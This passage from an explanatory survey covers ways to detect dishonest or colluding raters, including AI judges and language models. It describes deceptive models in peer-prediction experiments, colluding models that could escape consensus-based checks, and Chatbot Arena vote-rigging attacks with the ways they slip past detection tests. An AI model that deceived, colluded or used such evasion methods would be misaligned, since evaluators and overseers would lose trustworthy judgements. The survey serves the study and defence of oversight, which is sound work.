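Suppose half of all comments are toxic, and the careful, random and harsh raters call a comment toxic while the reversing rater says it is not. The careful rater's answer is nine times as likely for a toxic comment as for a harmless one, so it multiplies the odds that the comment is toxic by nine. The random rater's answer is equally likely either way and leaves the odds unchanged. The harsh rater's answer multiplies the odds by only 0.95/0.45, or 2.1, because this rater also calls many harmless comments toxic. The reversing rater's "not toxic" multiplies the odds by nine. The final odds that the comment is toxic are about 171 to 1, a probability of 99.4%.

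In the next round of step 2, this comment counts as 0.994 of a toxic comment and 0.006 of a harmless one in every rater's matrix. The reversing rater's disagreement is evidence for the majority's answer. A simple count of mistakes also understates how useful the harsh rater is. A "not toxic" answer from this rater raises the odds that the comment is harmless elevenfold, slightly more than the same answer from the careful rater does.

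AI judges with a known bias were similarly useful in simulations by *BayesJudge* (2026), which used AI judges to help recover human raters' confusion matrices. Some of the judges tended to favour the answer in a particular position. Two weak judges with opposite biases gave an error of 0.082, while pairing a strong, unbiased judge with either of them gave 0.110 or 0.130. One of the weak judges alone gave a slightly lower error, 0.078, so the benefit did not depend on having a pair.

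The matrix is more informative than an accuracy figure for detecting manipulation. On an even mix of comments, the harsh rater is right 75% of the time, and so is a rater who makes random mistakes on a quarter of them. The matrix shows that nearly all the harsh rater's errors go in one direction, but it doesn't show why.

### What can go wrong

The alternating procedure can settle on a solution that is better than those near it but not the best overall, so Ibrahim and colleagues warn that it needs a careful starting point. It also needs plenty of answers, because the number of quantities to estimate grows with the square of the number of labels. With nine raters, there are 19 quantities to estimate for two labels and 184 for five. On a small set of questions, a simpler model such as the one-coin version may work better, even though its assumptions are less realistic.

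Another assumption is that a rater is equally reliable on every item with the same true label. Later versions add a measure of each item's difficulty, but this leaves even more numbers to estimate.

The assumption that matters most here is that raters make their mistakes independently once the true label is given. In the example of three raters, suppose the second and third share some of their mistakes and therefore agree on 80% of comments instead of 62%. Their real accuracies are still 80 and 70%. The same equations now put them at 97 and 82%, and put the first rater, who is really the best at 90%, at only 75%. Shared mistakes look like shared knowledge. AI judges do share them: *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found 51 items that all nine of its judges got wrong. (Raters who agree because they are colluding cause the same problem on purpose.)

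### Raters who know nothing and raters who lie

Raykar and Yu (2011), in *Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, turned the confusion matrix into a single score for finding *spammers*, by which they mean raters who assign labels at random, perhaps without looking at the items. For two labels, the score is

spammer score = (share of toxic comments labelled "toxic" + share of harmless comments labelled "not toxic" − 1)²

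The score is close to zero for a spammer and close to one for a good rater. The careful rater in the table scores (0.9 + 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64, the harsh rater scores 0.25, and the random rater scores zero. A rater who calls every comment toxic also scores zero, despite being right about all the toxic ones.

The reversing rater scores 0.64, the same as the careful one. This makes sense if the aim is to find raters whose answers carry no information, because a tester who recognises a consistent reverser can flip the answers. But someone looking for manipulation should check the expression before squaring it, when it is +0.8 for the careful rater and −0.8 for the reverser.

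In *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (2012), Raykar and Yu built the score into an algorithm that repeatedly removes spammers and estimates the consensus from the remaining raters. The algorithm was at least as accurate as earlier methods on simulated and real data, and used significantly fewer raters.

Subramanian, Rosales and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating Crowdsourcing Participants in the Absence of Ground-Truth*, found the same weakness in a different score. They fit a model of all the raters and use it to calculate how probable each rater's label is, given everyone else's labels for that item. Raters whose labels are hard to predict score badly. One of their tests used 75 mammograms that three doctors had labelled, with biopsies to establish the truth, and added up to nine artificial raters who flipped the true label with a set probability.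 The honest raters' scores stayed fairly constant however many adversaries joined. The adversaries scored worst when they flipped half the labels, which amounts to answering at random. Those who flipped nearly all the labels scored about as well as those who flipped almost none, because their labels were about as predictable.

Overall accuracy fell considerably only when a large share of the raters were adversaries who consistently flipped the label. One such rater therefore does fairly little harm to the consensus, provided the tester uses a method that allows for reversal. A manipulator who lies only about certain items is harder to find, because a confusion matrix averages that rater's honest and dishonest answers together.

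### Testing voters on Chatbot Arena

Researchers have studied this kind of selective manipulation on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by public vote. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two models' ratings determines how often users are expected to prefer one to the other.

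When questions are open-ended, a single odd vote is almost worthless as evidence of manipulation. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) asked four motivated computer science students to compare models' answers to such questions, with clear guidelines and no time limit. Their agreement ranged from slightly below chance to only modestly above it. Removing votes that disagree with others would therefore remove many honest ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing the ranking of models that each user's votes imply, since people who disagree about particular answers tend to agree more about which models are better.

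Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, worked out both an attack on the site and a test for it. The attacker first learns to recognise the target model's answers. A simple classifier that counted words could do this with more than 95% accuracy on well-chosen prompts. The attacker then votes for the target whenever it appears. In simulations on real voting data, moving a highly ranked model up or down by one place usually took fewer than 1,000 such votes. (The site's developers, who worked with Huang and colleagues, knew of no real attempt.)

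Their test compares a user's whole voting record with the votes that honest users would be expected to cast. It starts with the probability of the record if the user is honest, treating the votes as independent, and converts this into a statistic that is larger for less probable records:

*T* = −2 × ln(P(vote 1) × P(vote 2) × … × P(vote *n*))

The tester then simulates many honest users with the same number of votes and calculates *T* for each. The *p*-value is the share of simulated users whose *T* is at least as large as the real user's. Huang and colleagues flag a user whose *p*-value is below 1%.

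As a simplified example, suppose a user votes on 20 pairs of models, and in each pair honest users prefer the stronger model 80% of the time. An honest user will choose the weaker model about four times, which gives a *T* of 20.0. Someone who votes at random will choose it about ten times, which gives a *T* of 36.7. Only 0.26% of honest users would choose the weaker model ten or more times, so the test flags the random voter.

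In Huang and colleagues' simulations, the test detected attackers who voted for their target and picked at random between other models. It failed against attackers who followed the public leaderboard whenever the target was absent, because their votes then looked like everyone else's. The test is also one-sided, so a user in the example who chose the stronger model all 20 times would pass with the lowest possible *T*, 8.9, although only about 1% of honest users are that consistent.

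Testing is also difficult because the site has many users who each cast few votes. Huang and colleagues' data contain 1.67 million votes from 477,322 users, an average of about three and a half each. Someone who casts four random votes will typically choose the weaker model twice, but so would 18% of honest users. An attacker who can spread votes over many accounts never gives any one account enough votes for a useful test. Even if every user were honest, a 1% threshold would flag nearly 4,800 of them.

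### Setting a trap in the leaderboard

To counter attackers who copy the public leaderboard, Huang and colleagues propose that the site add a little random noise to the models' ratings before publishing them and keep the true ratings private. An attacker who uses the published ratings to imitate honest users would then also copy the errors this noise introduces.

The tester can now compare two specific explanations of a voting record:

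likelihood ratio = P(record | votes follow the published ratings) / P(record | votes follow the true ratings)

A high ratio suggests that the user is copying the leaderboard. Honest users shouldn't produce one, because they don't know which models they are comparing when they vote. In the simulations, this test could detect attackers whom the first test had missed, and more noise made them easier to detect. But the noise also makes the leaderboard less accurate for everyone who reads it. Huang and colleagues measured this as the average number of places a model moved, and larger amounts of noise changed the order significantly. The method also depends on attackers trusting the published ratings, which someone who had tested the models privately could ignore.

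A second attack, published the same month, makes detection harder. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that a vote between any two models slightly affects the ratings of all the others. Their attacker identifies both models in every pair and casts whichever vote helps the target most, even when the target isn't one of them. With 20,000 votes, this raised a model by about ten places on average, compared with about four when attackers acted only if the target appeared.

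Min and colleagues tried three defences. The first suspends users who give the same response many times in a row. It works well against attackers who abstain whenever their target is absent. Even when it allowed 100 repetitions before suspending a user, it removed 80% of the places these attackers gained in the ranking. A slightly more careful attacker can avoid suspension by varying their votes.

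The second defence, Huang and colleagues' likelihood test, detected one version of the new attack. But when the attacker made about 20% of the votes normal ones, detection fell to 20%, and the attacker lost less than 15% of the improvement in ranking. Another version, which relies only on the public ratings, was hard to detect even without normal votes mixed in.

The third defence discards individual votes that contradict a strong favourite, whoever cast them. At its loosest setting, which discards a vote only if the losing model would normally win more than 90% of the time, the two versions of the new attack still gained ten and nine places. At the strictest setting, 70%, they gained six and seven. This benefit is small, and the rule also discards many honest votes. If users prefer one model to another 75% of the time, the strictest setting discards the honest votes of the 25% who disagree.

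The altered leaderboard is the only one of these defences that gives the tester information the attacker lacks. The others compare votes with a public pattern that an attacker can copy.

### Scoring answers by how well they predict others

*Peer prediction* is a group of methods for getting people to answer honestly when nobody can check their answers. Each participant's reward depends on how much their answer helps predict what other participants say. The idea is that people who know something about a question share information that someone making up an answer lacks.

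*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* adapts this to language models. Several models answer the same question, and a separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer is, both before and after it sees another's. The participant whose answer the expert has just seen gets the score:

score = ln P(peer's answer | this answer) − ln P(peer's answer)

If seeing an answer raises the expert's probability for the peer's answer from 20 to 60%, the score is ln 3, or 1.1. If the probability falls from 20 to 10%, the score is −0.7. Each participant is paired with every other, and its final score is the average across those pairings. The answers can be several hundred words of reasoning, where a majority vote would not work.

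A model can score well without agreeing with the other models. If it solves a tricky problem correctly, its answer may help the expert predict the mistakes that weaker models will make. To check that the method was not simply rewarding similarity to an honest majority, the study also tested it with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models and with models from different families, and the main results held.

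The study includes two theorems. If all participants and experts start with the same beliefs about how answers are related, nobody can expect to gain by lying as long as everyone else is honest. If their starting beliefs differ, this remains approximately true for large and varied groups. Both theorems consider only one participant lying alone, so neither covers collusion. They also establish only whether lying would raise a participant's expected score. They don't predict the behavior of a model that was never trained to earn these scores or that someone else has tampered with, so experiments have to show whether the method is useful for detection.

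### How well peer prediction detects deception

In the experiments, copies of the same model received different instructions, so that some answered honestly and others tried to deceive. The questions came from a set of 37,079 covering 85 subjects. In most combinations of expert and participants, the honest copy outscored the deceptive one on 55% to 80% of questions.

A 75% success rate is weak evidence about any single answer but strong evidence over a long record. If a pair of models answers 100 independent questions, that rate is five standard errors from the 50% expected by chance. With one pairing of expert and participants, however, the honest copy won on only 44% of questions. More questions would then make a tester surer of the wrong answer, so it is essential to try out the expert on some trusted items first, as the study recommends.

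Most surprisingly, a weak expert can be better than a strong one. A model that graded answers directly did worse than random guessing at identifying the honest ones when the participants were 5 to 20 times its size, but peer prediction still worked when the participants were over 100 times the size of the expert. The study's explanation is that a weak expert has to rely on what it reads, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more than those of a strong expert, which can often work out the answer alone. However, the pattern is not perfectly regular, as the highest success rate of any pairing, 81%, came from an expert with 7 billion parameters judging participants with 1.5 billion.

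Most of the deceptive models were following an instruction to deceive, and this kind of deception may be easier to spot than deception that develops by itself. So the study also tested a model that had learned from ordinary training on human feedback to mislead people, and found similar trends.

Performance varied much more by subject. The correlation between a model's scores and its actual accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities. In general knowledge it was −0.56, meaning that more accurate models tended to get lower scores. A tester could not safely use the method for political questions, for example, just because it worked in mathematics.

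Scores also depend on the number of deceivers. With four participants and an expert of 7 billion parameters, a single deceiver scored worse than the honest models, but two or three deceivers scored better. With a much smaller expert, the honest models still scored better when two of the four participants were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were. The deceivers had all received the same instruction to deceive, but they did not coordinate their answers.

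## Can collusion be detected when the colluders agree with one another?

Colluders shift the consensus towards their own answers, and once they are a majority, the honest members become the outliers. Peer prediction has a similar weakness, because two models that agree on an answer in advance could both score well. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* largely leaves collusion to further research.

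Colluders usually have to agree with one another to move a result, and they often agree more than honest members would. A tester can therefore look for *excess agreement*, meaning more agreement than the members' accuracy would produce. In numerical forecasts, it appears as answers that are suspiciously close together. With labels or multiple-choice answers, the tester can count how often members give the same answer.

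### Why shared mistakes matter most

Two good raters often agree simply because they are often right, so a high agreement rate is not suspicious by itself. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, developed a more useful test for pairs of web sources that may have copied facts from each other. It works equally well for raters. If each rater is wrong with probability *e*, works independently, and picks among *n* wrong options at random, then

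P(both right) = (1 − *e*)²

P(same wrong answer) = *e*²/*n*

Suppose two raters each answer 80% of 300 items correctly, and each item has one right option and three wrong ones. If they work independently, they should give the same wrong answer on only about 4 items (300 × 0.2²/3). Now suppose one copies half of its answers from the other and works out the rest alone.

| | Both work independently | One copies half its answers |
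|---|---|---|
| Both right | 192 | 216 |
| Same wrong answer | 4 | 32 |
| Different answers | 104 | 52 |

Copying multiplies the number of shared mistakes by eight but increases the number of shared right answers by only an eighth. This is because careful raters already agree on the one right answer, while independent mistakes are spread across three wrong options.

The ratio between the columns measures the strength of each item as evidence. Each shared right answer multiplies the odds of copying by 1.125, each shared mistake multiplies them by 8, and each disagreement halves them. One shared mistake therefore counts as much as nearly 18 shared right answers. Thirty shared mistakes look like strong evidence of copying, because fewer than one in a quadrillion independent pairs would have that many.

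### Honest raters who make the same mistakes

That tiny probability depends on the raters' errors being independent. Suppose instead that both raters fail on the same 12% of items and choose the same wrong option on 87% of those items. Each can still be right on 80% of items overall, but they should share about 31 mistakes (300 × 0.12 × 0.87), so a pair with 30 would be ordinary.

Raters can give the same wrong answer without coordinating. Suppose a fifth of the items are hard, and each rater fails on 76% of those but only 6% of the rest. Two raters who never communicate will both fail on about 12% of all items. If raters choose one tempting wrong option in 93% of their mistakes, and the other two in 5% and 2%, two raters who are both wrong will choose the same option 87% of the time.

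Dong and colleagues extend their model to allow for tempting options by replacing the 1/*n* in the formula with the real chance that two wrong sources give the same answer. They also point out that a common false answer is only weak evidence of copying. In the example, this replacement raises the expected number of shared mistakes from 4 to about 10. The rest of the rise, to 31, comes from items that are hard for both raters. Language models can share difficulties on this scale. For example, the nine AI judges all failed on the same 51 items.

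A tester therefore can't calculate a fair threshold from accuracy alone. A better method is to count the mistakes that other pairs of models share on the same items, preferably pairs with no opportunity to collude. If such pairs typically share about 31 mistakes, a pair that shares 55 of a possible 60 deserves investigation. But two models from the same developer may share more errors than two unrelated ones, so the comparison pairs should be about as closely related as the suspected pair.

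Large panels also contain many pairs. A hundred raters form 4,950 pairs, so a test that wrongly flags 1% of honest pairs would flag about 50 of them. Checking every pair can be slow too. Li, Dong and colleagues report in *Scaling up Copy Detection* that finding the right answers can take 10 to 100 times longer when a method checks for copying.

### Finding copies without an answer key

Counting shared mistakes seems to require the right answers, which the tester doesn't have. Dong and colleagues' algorithm works without them by alternating between two estimates, much as the Dawid–Skene method does. It estimates which sources depend on each other, gives less weight to the votes of likely copies, and picks the answers with the highest weighted vote. It then uses those answers to estimate the dependence again.

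In one example, five sources list the employers of five researchers. The first source is right about all five. The fourth and fifth copied from the third and added some errors. A simple majority vote gets the employers of three researchers wrong, because the copied mistakes outnumber the right answers.

At first the algorithm puts the probability of dependence at 0.87 for the first two sources, which share three answers, and at 0.99 for each pair among the other three. After it discounts the copies and votes again, all the answers that the first two share look correct, and their probability of dependence falls to 0.18. The other three still share apparent mistakes, so the probability for each pair of them stays at 0.97 or more. The algorithm now gives the correct answer for four of the five researchers, and a version that also weights the sources by their estimated accuracy gives the correct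 answer for all five.

The algorithm must discount the copies from the first round. Otherwise their answers win the first vote and it treats those answers as correct. The copies then appear to share only right answers, which removes the best evidence against them. Colluders can hide behind a consensus in this way, so a tester should not settle on a majority answer before looking for shared mistakes.

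A high probability of dependence does not show who copied whom. If the answers two raters share are much more or less accurate than one rater's answers overall, that rater is more likely to be the copier. Both may also have copied from a third source that the tester has never seen. The test would still detect dependence, but it couldn't identify where it came from.

### Using the whole table of agreement rates

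The agreement rates of honest raters also have to be consistent with one another, so all the pairs together give the tester more evidence than any single pair. Suppose two more raters join the three independent raters from earlier, who label comments with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%. Each newcomer agrees with those three on 66%, 62% and 58% of comments, respectively. By the same formula, each newcomer is right 70% of the time, and two such raters should agree with each other on 58% of comments. If they agree on 95%, something besides the correct labels must be making their answers match.

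Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, extend this idea to the full Dawid–Skene model. With *K* possible labels, *K*² numbers describe each honest rater and determine how often any two of them agree. A table of the honest raters' agreement rates therefore has a simple pattern, however many raters there are. (In the language of linear algebra, it has low rank once the diagonal is set aside.)

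The method tries to express each rater's agreement rates as a combination of other raters' rates, then sorts the raters into two groups according to whose rates help explain whose. It cannot identify the honest group from the table, so the tester has to either assume that it is the larger one or name one rater who is certainly honest. The method then condenses the other group's answers into a single vote to keep any useful information they contain.

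The method assumes that honest raters make independent errors and do better than chance, that more than *K*² of them have distinct patterns of answers, where *K* is the number of labels, and that the colluders choose their answers without seeing those of the honest raters. The second assumption requires at least five honest raters for two labels and at least ten for three, so a panel of nine AI models would be too small for any task with three labels.

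In one simulation, 60 raters sorted 5,000 items into three classes, each labeling about a fifth of them. The colluders gave an agreed wrong answer on a chosen set of items and the right answer everywhere else. When they corrupted half the items, the ordinary Dawid–Skene method's accuracy fell quickly to 50% as more colluders joined. Traganitis and Giannakis's method identified the colluders almost perfectly. With one trusted rater, it also produced more accurate labels than the alternatives for most numbers of colluders.

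Colluders who made ordinary-looking mistakes on the remaining items were harder to catch. When they made up 30% of the raters and corrupted only a small share of the items, the method put everyone in the same group and detected nobody. Like individual manipulators, colluders are most likely to escape detection when they corrupt only a few valuable items.

### Workers who all copy the same language model

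People who all ask the same chatbot can show excess agreement without knowing of each other. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem among online workers hired to supply human judgements. It cites an estimate that up to 40% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk used language models to cheat on a summarising task. Ordinary peer prediction can reward such workers because copied answers predict each other well.

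Zhang and colleagues start with an existing score that rewards two workers for giving the same answer to the same question, but subtracts how often their answers to different questions would match. The subtraction stops workers from earning points by repeating a popular answer. For instance, if only 5% of comments are toxic, someone who always answers "not toxic" will agree with others most of the time without reading anything.

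In their improved method, the requester asks a language model the same questions and calculates the score separately for each answer the model gives, so the score rewards only what workers know beyond the model's answer. Suppose the model calls 100 comments toxic, and two honest workers each call 70 of them toxic and give the same label to 80. Their labels on randomly paired comments would match 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), so their score is 0.80 − 0.58 = 0.22. A worker who copies the model calls all 100 toxic. This worker agrees with an honest one on 70% of comments, but would also match 70% of the time on randomly paired comments, and so scores zero.

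To test it, Zhang and colleagues replaced some of the workers in real collections of human labels with simulated cheaters. Up to 20% copied GPT-4, up to 20% answered at random, and up to 20% mostly gave the most common label. The table shows the AUC, which here is the chance that an honest worker gets a better score than a cheater.

| What the workers judged | Plain agreement | Dawid–Skene | Conditioned on the model |
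|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Offensive comments | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Toxic comments | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Preferences between two AI answers | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.85 |

On the first three tasks, the existing score did nearly as well as the new one without any answers from a model (0.84 to 0.92). The improvement was much larger for preferences, where the existing score reached only 0.70. The new score also failed less badly in difficult crowds. In the worst tenth of simulated crowds, its AUC for preferences was at most 0.77. The Dawid–Skene method's AUC was at most 0.41 in its worst tenth, which means that method tended to rank cheaters above honest workers.

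The method works only if, after accounting for the model's answers, honest workers have more in common with each other than copiers have with each other or with honest workers. Zhang and colleagues found that this generally held when the requester used the same model as the cheaters. When the requester used a different model, the copied answers often remained partly correlated with human answers. A requester who doesn't know which model the cheaters used can score each worker with several candidate models and keep the lowest score. In most of the tests, having the model's answers to half of the questions was enough to beat the existing score.

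Cheaters who do the work and then blend their own judgement with the model's can still evade detection. Older methods such as Dawid–Skene work well when there are few copiers, or when each uses a different model, because the copiers' answers then differ from most of the others.

Conditioning on a suspected common source could also help with a panel of AI systems. If several of them are built on the same underlying model, the tester can ask that model the same questions and see how much agreement remains after accounting for its answers. Any remaining agreement would need another explanation, though not necessarily collusion.

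### Reviewers who bid on each other's papers

Computer science conferences have a problem with collusion. They ask reviewers to bid for the papers they would like to review, and many reviewers have submitted papers of their own. In a *collusion ring*, reviewers bid for each other's papers to recommend them for acceptance. A ring should therefore appear in the bidding data as a group with unusually many mutual bids.

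Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding*, tested whether existing fraud-detection algorithms could find such rings. They planted artificial rings in two sets of bids, one based on real bids from a 2021 AI conference with 596 reviewers and the other partly synthetic with 2,483 reviewers. They varied the size of the ring and the share of possible connections within it, and treated all the original reviewers as honest.

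The algorithms could find large, dense rings but missed many smaller ones. When ten colluders bid on all of each other's papers, the best algorithm's list of suspects overlapped with the true ring by only 31% on average. Overlap is the number of people in both groups divided by the number in at least one. If an algorithm listed five of the ten colluders and five innocent reviewers, its overlap would be 5/15, or 33%.

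Detection is difficult partly because honest reviewers form dense groups too, presumably since specialists in a small field want to read each other's work. But the algorithms also missed some rings that were denser than any honest group of the same size. Conference organizers don't know how large a ring to look for, and an algorithm may rank a larger, looser group of honest reviewers as more suspicious than the ring.

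Undetected colluders could still gain a lot. They reviewed up to 30% of the ring's papers in the first dataset and up to 24% in the second. Up to 54% of the colluders in the first dataset and up to 35% in the second had at least one paper reviewed by another member of the ring.

These results are based only on bids, and Jecmen and colleagues suggest adding other information, such as how closely a paper matches a reviewer's past work. A bid on a paper far outside someone's field is harder to explain innocently. They also warn that a false accusation could damage an honest researcher's reputation, so a list with this many innocent names is unsuitable grounds for punishment.

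### When the data cannot say who is honest

Even a perfect measurement of agreement may not show which group is colluding. Imagine ten raters in two groups of five. Within each group, everyone gives every comment the same label, and the two groups always contradict each other. Toxic and harmless comments are equally common. Perhaps the first group is honest and the second has agreed to reverse every label, or perhaps it is the other way round. Exchanging the labels "honest" and "colluding" changes nothing in the data:

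P(answers | first group honest) = P(answers | second group honest)

A rule that uses only the answers must give the same result in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. More comments won't help if the groups keep contradicting each other, but outside knowledge can. For example, if the tester knew that only 5% of comments were toxic, the group that rarely labeled comments toxic would be more credible.

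*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) describes a more general version of the problem. Whenever fewer than half of the raters are reliable, the others can imitate them exactly, except for shuffling which items get which ratings. If a fifth of the raters are reliable, the rest could form four such imitations, and the tester would see five equally internally consistent groups. An honest majority would rule this out, but the tester has to assume there is one because they can't confirm it from the answers.

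### Breaking the tie with trusted items

A *trusted item* is a question whose right answer the tester knows independently of the panel. In the two-group example, suppose honest raters are right 90% of the time, so a group that reverses their labels is right 10% of the time. Each trusted item the first group gets right then multiplies the odds that it is the honest group by nine. If the odds start even, three right answers in a row raise them to 729 to 1.

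Less accurate raters require more trusted items. If honest raters were right only 60% of the time, each item would multiply or divide the odds by 1.5. If the first group were right on 15 of 25 trusted items and the second on the other 10, the odds would be only about 7.6 to 1.

Steinhardt and colleagues prove that a modest number of trusted judgements can be enough even for a huge panel in which most raters are colluding. In the simplest version of their theorem, there are as many items as raters, each item has a quality between 0 and 1, and the tester wants to find the best ones. Let *α* be the share of reliable raters, *β* the share of items that the tester wants to select, and *ε* the loss in average quality that the tester will accept. The amount of work required is then at least proportional to

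ratings by each rater: 1 / (*β* *α*³ *ε*⁴)

ratings by the tester: log(1 / (*αβε*)) / (*β* *ε*²)

With that much work, the method has at least a 99% chance of selecting items whose average quality is no more than *ε* below that of the true best. Neither formula contains the number of raters, so the tester's work doesn't grow with the panel. Halving the proportion of reliable raters multiplies each rater's work by eight but barely affects the tester's. Halving the acceptable loss multiplies each rater's work by 16 and the tester's by a little more than four. The theorem doesn't give the constants, so the formulas can't be used to calculate how many trusted items a particular panel needs.

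The proof works because reliable raters roughly agree and so must form one large cluster. If a fifth of the raters are reliable, at most five separate clusters can be that large, and the tester can check each one against a few of their own ratings. Two raters may have rated none of the same items, so the method first uses the overall pattern of ratings to estimate the missing ones.

The theorem allows the unreliable raters to collude in any way they like, with full knowledge of how the reliable ones behave. In return, it requires several things of everyone else:

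- Reliable raters must make independent errors.
- They must rank items in roughly the same order as the tester, though some may be harsher than others.
- The tester must assign items to raters at random.
- The tester's own ratings, which may contain random errors, must be independent of the colluders' answers.

Steinhardt and colleagues meet the last requirement by having the tester rate items only after everyone else has finished. If colluders knew in advance which items the tester would check, they could answer those honestly and lie about the rest.

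For AI models, the hardest condition to satisfy is that errors be independent, since even honest models may have learned the same mistakes. The theorem also guarantees only a good selection of items and does not identify the colluders. Trusted items can show that one group of models is wrong, but its members may have copied the same faulty source without intending to influence the result.

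## When is the consensus wrong and the outlier right?

Comparing an answer with its peers works only if the peers are unlikely to be wrong in the same way. Nine people who read the same false report will agree with each other, and a tenth who never saw it will look wrong. AI models learn from much the same text, so a tester needs to know how often they share mistakes before using some of them to check the others.

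### How often AI models share mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For every pair of models, they took only the questions that both got wrong and counted how often both chose the same wrong option.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected if mistakes were random |
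|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Every pair of models on HuggingFace and 97.5% of pairs on Helm chose the same wrong option more often than they would have if their mistakes were random. This is a weak test, since some wrong options look right to nearly everyone. One pair on Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer, chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

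Models from the same company shared more mistakes, as did models with the same architecture. On Helm, though, accuracy mattered more than company. Coming from the same company was associated with about two more percentage points of agreement, while each standard deviation of either model's accuracy was associated with more than five. A tester who picks the best model from each of nine companies may therefore get a less independent panel than the number of companies suggests.

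Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure called CAPA, which corrects a pair's agreement rate for the two models' accuracy:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two independent models with those accuracies would give the same answer. For two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions, like the raters in the earlier copying example, it is 65.3%. If they agree on 75%, CAPA is 0.28. A CAPA of zero means they agree no more often than independent models would, and one is the maximum. The full version uses the probability each model gives every option, so two models that split 51 to 49 and 49 to 51 count as nearly identical even though their top answers differ. With this measure, Goel and colleagues also find that models make more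 similar mistakes as they become more capable.

More recent models show the same problem. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 questions with four options each. When models failed, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. (If this is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, it is somewhat inflated, because a model that fails alone always agrees with itself.)

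A majority vote of the 15 models scored 0.843, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models, whose average was 0.746, so someone who didn't know which model was best would have done well to follow it. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. That is about 300 questions, compared with 257 for the vote, so on about 43 questions the vote was wrong when at least one model was right. Gemini got 19 more questions right than the vote did, so it must have been right on at least 19 questions that the vote got wrong. A rule that flagged every departure from the vote would have flagged all of those correct answers.

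Some shared mistakes come from faults in the questions. Several of the hardest items in the Colombian test depended on a document that the models never received, and one had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". If the answer key is wrong, good models will be marked wrong together for giving the right answer. Faulty questions could partly explain why more capable models share more mistakes, since the questions that strong models still miss are more likely to be defective.

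### How many opinions a panel contains

Correlated errors limit what a tester gains from a larger panel. Suppose that the errors of *n* members all have the same variance *σ*² and that the correlation between any two of them is *ρ*. Then

variance of the average error = *σ*² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) / *n*

With independent members it would be *σ*²/*n*. The *effective panel size* is the number of independent members whose average would be equally accurate:

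effective panel size = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Nine members with a correlation of 0.5 have an effective size of 9/5, or 1.8.

| Correlation *ρ* | Nine members | Thirty members | Any number of members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 30 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 7.7 | under 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | under 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | under 1.2 |

The formula for a panel's effective size comes from survey sampling, where people in the same household or village tend to give similar answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* applies it to nine AI judges from seven model families. The judges had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which gave the panel an effective size of 2.18. The last four judges together added only 0.22 to that size. The panel's vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single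 judge on 71.8%. On a second dataset, the best judge was right on 84.2% of items and the panel on 77.7%.

All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and they were wrong on 29 of those. Nine judges with the same accuracy but independent errors would almost never all give the same wrong answer. Some of the 29 may be matters of opinion, because the "right" answer was the majority label of 100 human annotators and the study deliberately included items that divided them. But difficulty alone doesn't explain the shared errors. When the study shuffled each judge's errors among items that had divided the annotators to a similar degree, the average correlation between judges' errors dropped to 0.06.

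Numerical estimates give an even smaller effective size. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers from 15 fairly small models to 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. They measured errors in orders of magnitude, so an answer ten times too high has an error of one. Errors from two different models correlated at 0.591, and at that correlation thirty answers are equivalent to 1.65 independent ones. Errors in two answers from the same model correlated at 0.906, which makes thirty answers equivalent to 1.10 independent ones.

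Teams of thirty copies of one model had a median of 1.7% less error than a single copy. If the copies had been unbiased and independent on each question, the reduction would have been 74 to 79%. Repeating a prompt therefore shows how noisy a model is but barely improves the answer. Fortuna and Bertalanič marked 5.5% of the questions as possibly having a wrong key, but removing them changed the models' shared error by only about 5%, so faulty keys were not the main reason for the small improvement.

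A panel's effective size can increase even as its average error gets worse. If the errors of nine members have a shared part and an individual part, each with a variance of 1, the correlation is 0.5, the effective size is 1.8, and the average error has a variance of 1.11. If every member becomes more erratic and the variance of the individual part rises to 4, the correlation drops to 0.2 and the effective size almost doubles to 3.5, but the variance of the average error rises to 1.44. Faults and manipulation can make a panel look more independent in the same way, so a tester should check both the correlation and the size of the errors.

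### What shared errors do to an outlier rule

Splitting each error into a shared and an individual part also shows why peer comparison can miss a large mistake:

answer = truth + shared error + individual error

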